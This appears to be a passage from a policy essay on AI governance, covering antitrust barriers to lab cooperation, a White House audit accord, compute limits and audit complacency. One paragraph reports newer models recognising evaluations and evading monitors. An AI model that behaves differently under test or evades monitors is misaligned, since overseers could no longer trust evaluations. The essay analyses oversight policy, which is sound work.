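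The companies may also fear that agreeing to slow down together would be illegal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines how American antitrust law, which stops competitors from conspiring against their customers, might apply to cooperation on safety. A joint pause could look like an agreement to restrict output, and sharing test results could reveal commercially sensitive information. Even if the companies would win in court, the risk of a lawsuit may deter them. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators what kinds of cooperation they would permit. Felstead proposes new legislation or official guidance to protect cooperation that improves safety.

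AI companies have already begun to cooperate through ordinary near-term work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, agreed to exchange safety information. Felstead argues that such projects can reduce hostility and give each company a stake in the others' safety. Joint tests could also make a shared pause possible, since companies must agree on how to measure danger before they can agree to stop when a model crosses a danger threshold.

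A law could go further than an agreement between companies by making outside testing compulsory and penalising companies that ignore the results. The accord leaves room for federal legislation, and three proposals on frontier AI were before Congress in December. Testing would slow development only if the law also gave someone the power to act on the results.

The forecast that Gan uses for the 18-month takeoff includes an example of such a system, in which outside assessors estimate the risk from each company and the government sets a maximum. The AI Futures Project judged that this would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, though these numbers are guesses. The accord supplies people who could estimate the risk, but unlike this system, it doesn't give anyone the power to say that the risk is too high.

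Defenders of near-term work reply to critics of audits that no limit can be enforced without people who can audit models. This is more true of some limits than others. Enforcing a maximum level of risk depends on evaluators who can recognise a dangerous model, while enforcing a limit on computing power, or on the share of company spending that goes to capability research, depends more on checking chips, electricity and accounting records. Governments could start building that kind of inspection without any progress in making chatbots behave. They would still need to test models to decide how strict the limit should be and when to relax it.

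The tests may also become less useful. If newer models are better at recognising evaluations and evading monitors, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.2 Astra, a limit based on test results will become harder to enforce just as models become more dangerous. A government could respond by requiring companies to stop when evaluators can't establish that a model is safe. This would treat uncertainty as a reason for delay, as OpenAI did in August, and give developers a strong incentive to build models that outsiders can test.

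### Whether audits make the race look respectable

Audits and frameworks could also make a limit less likely. A company that has hired an auditor can tell the public that someone is checking its work, and a government that has announced an accord can tell people who want a slowdown that it has already acted. In this version of the complacency chain, people are reassured by an institution instead of a well-behaved model. The worry is strongest for measures that require little of companies and don't change their plans, as is true of much of the accord so far.

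There is little sign yet that the accord had this effect. Hiscott and Hendrycks's report on it also covers the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Most Americans still thought in October that AI was developing too fast. But these are poor tests of whether the accord reassured officials, who would have to write and enforce any limit. The objection would have much better evidence if Congress rejected a binding rule on the grounds that the companies were already under audit.

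The evidence from the companies is mixed. OpenAI's framework and tests did not slow the whole industry, and the company used them to decide how to release dangerous capabilities as well as when to hold them back. But the company also stopped work and gave up a planned release because of them, to its own disadvantage. Without them, it would have had fewer reasons to hesitate. The objection is therefore stronger against institutions that only certify what a company already planned to do than against those that have made a company change its plans.

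It is better to build these institutions early. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. The White House accord gave companies about that long just to hire their auditors. If a government waited until the danger was unmistakable to train inspectors, it could have the authority to stop a dangerous project but no one ready to identify it.
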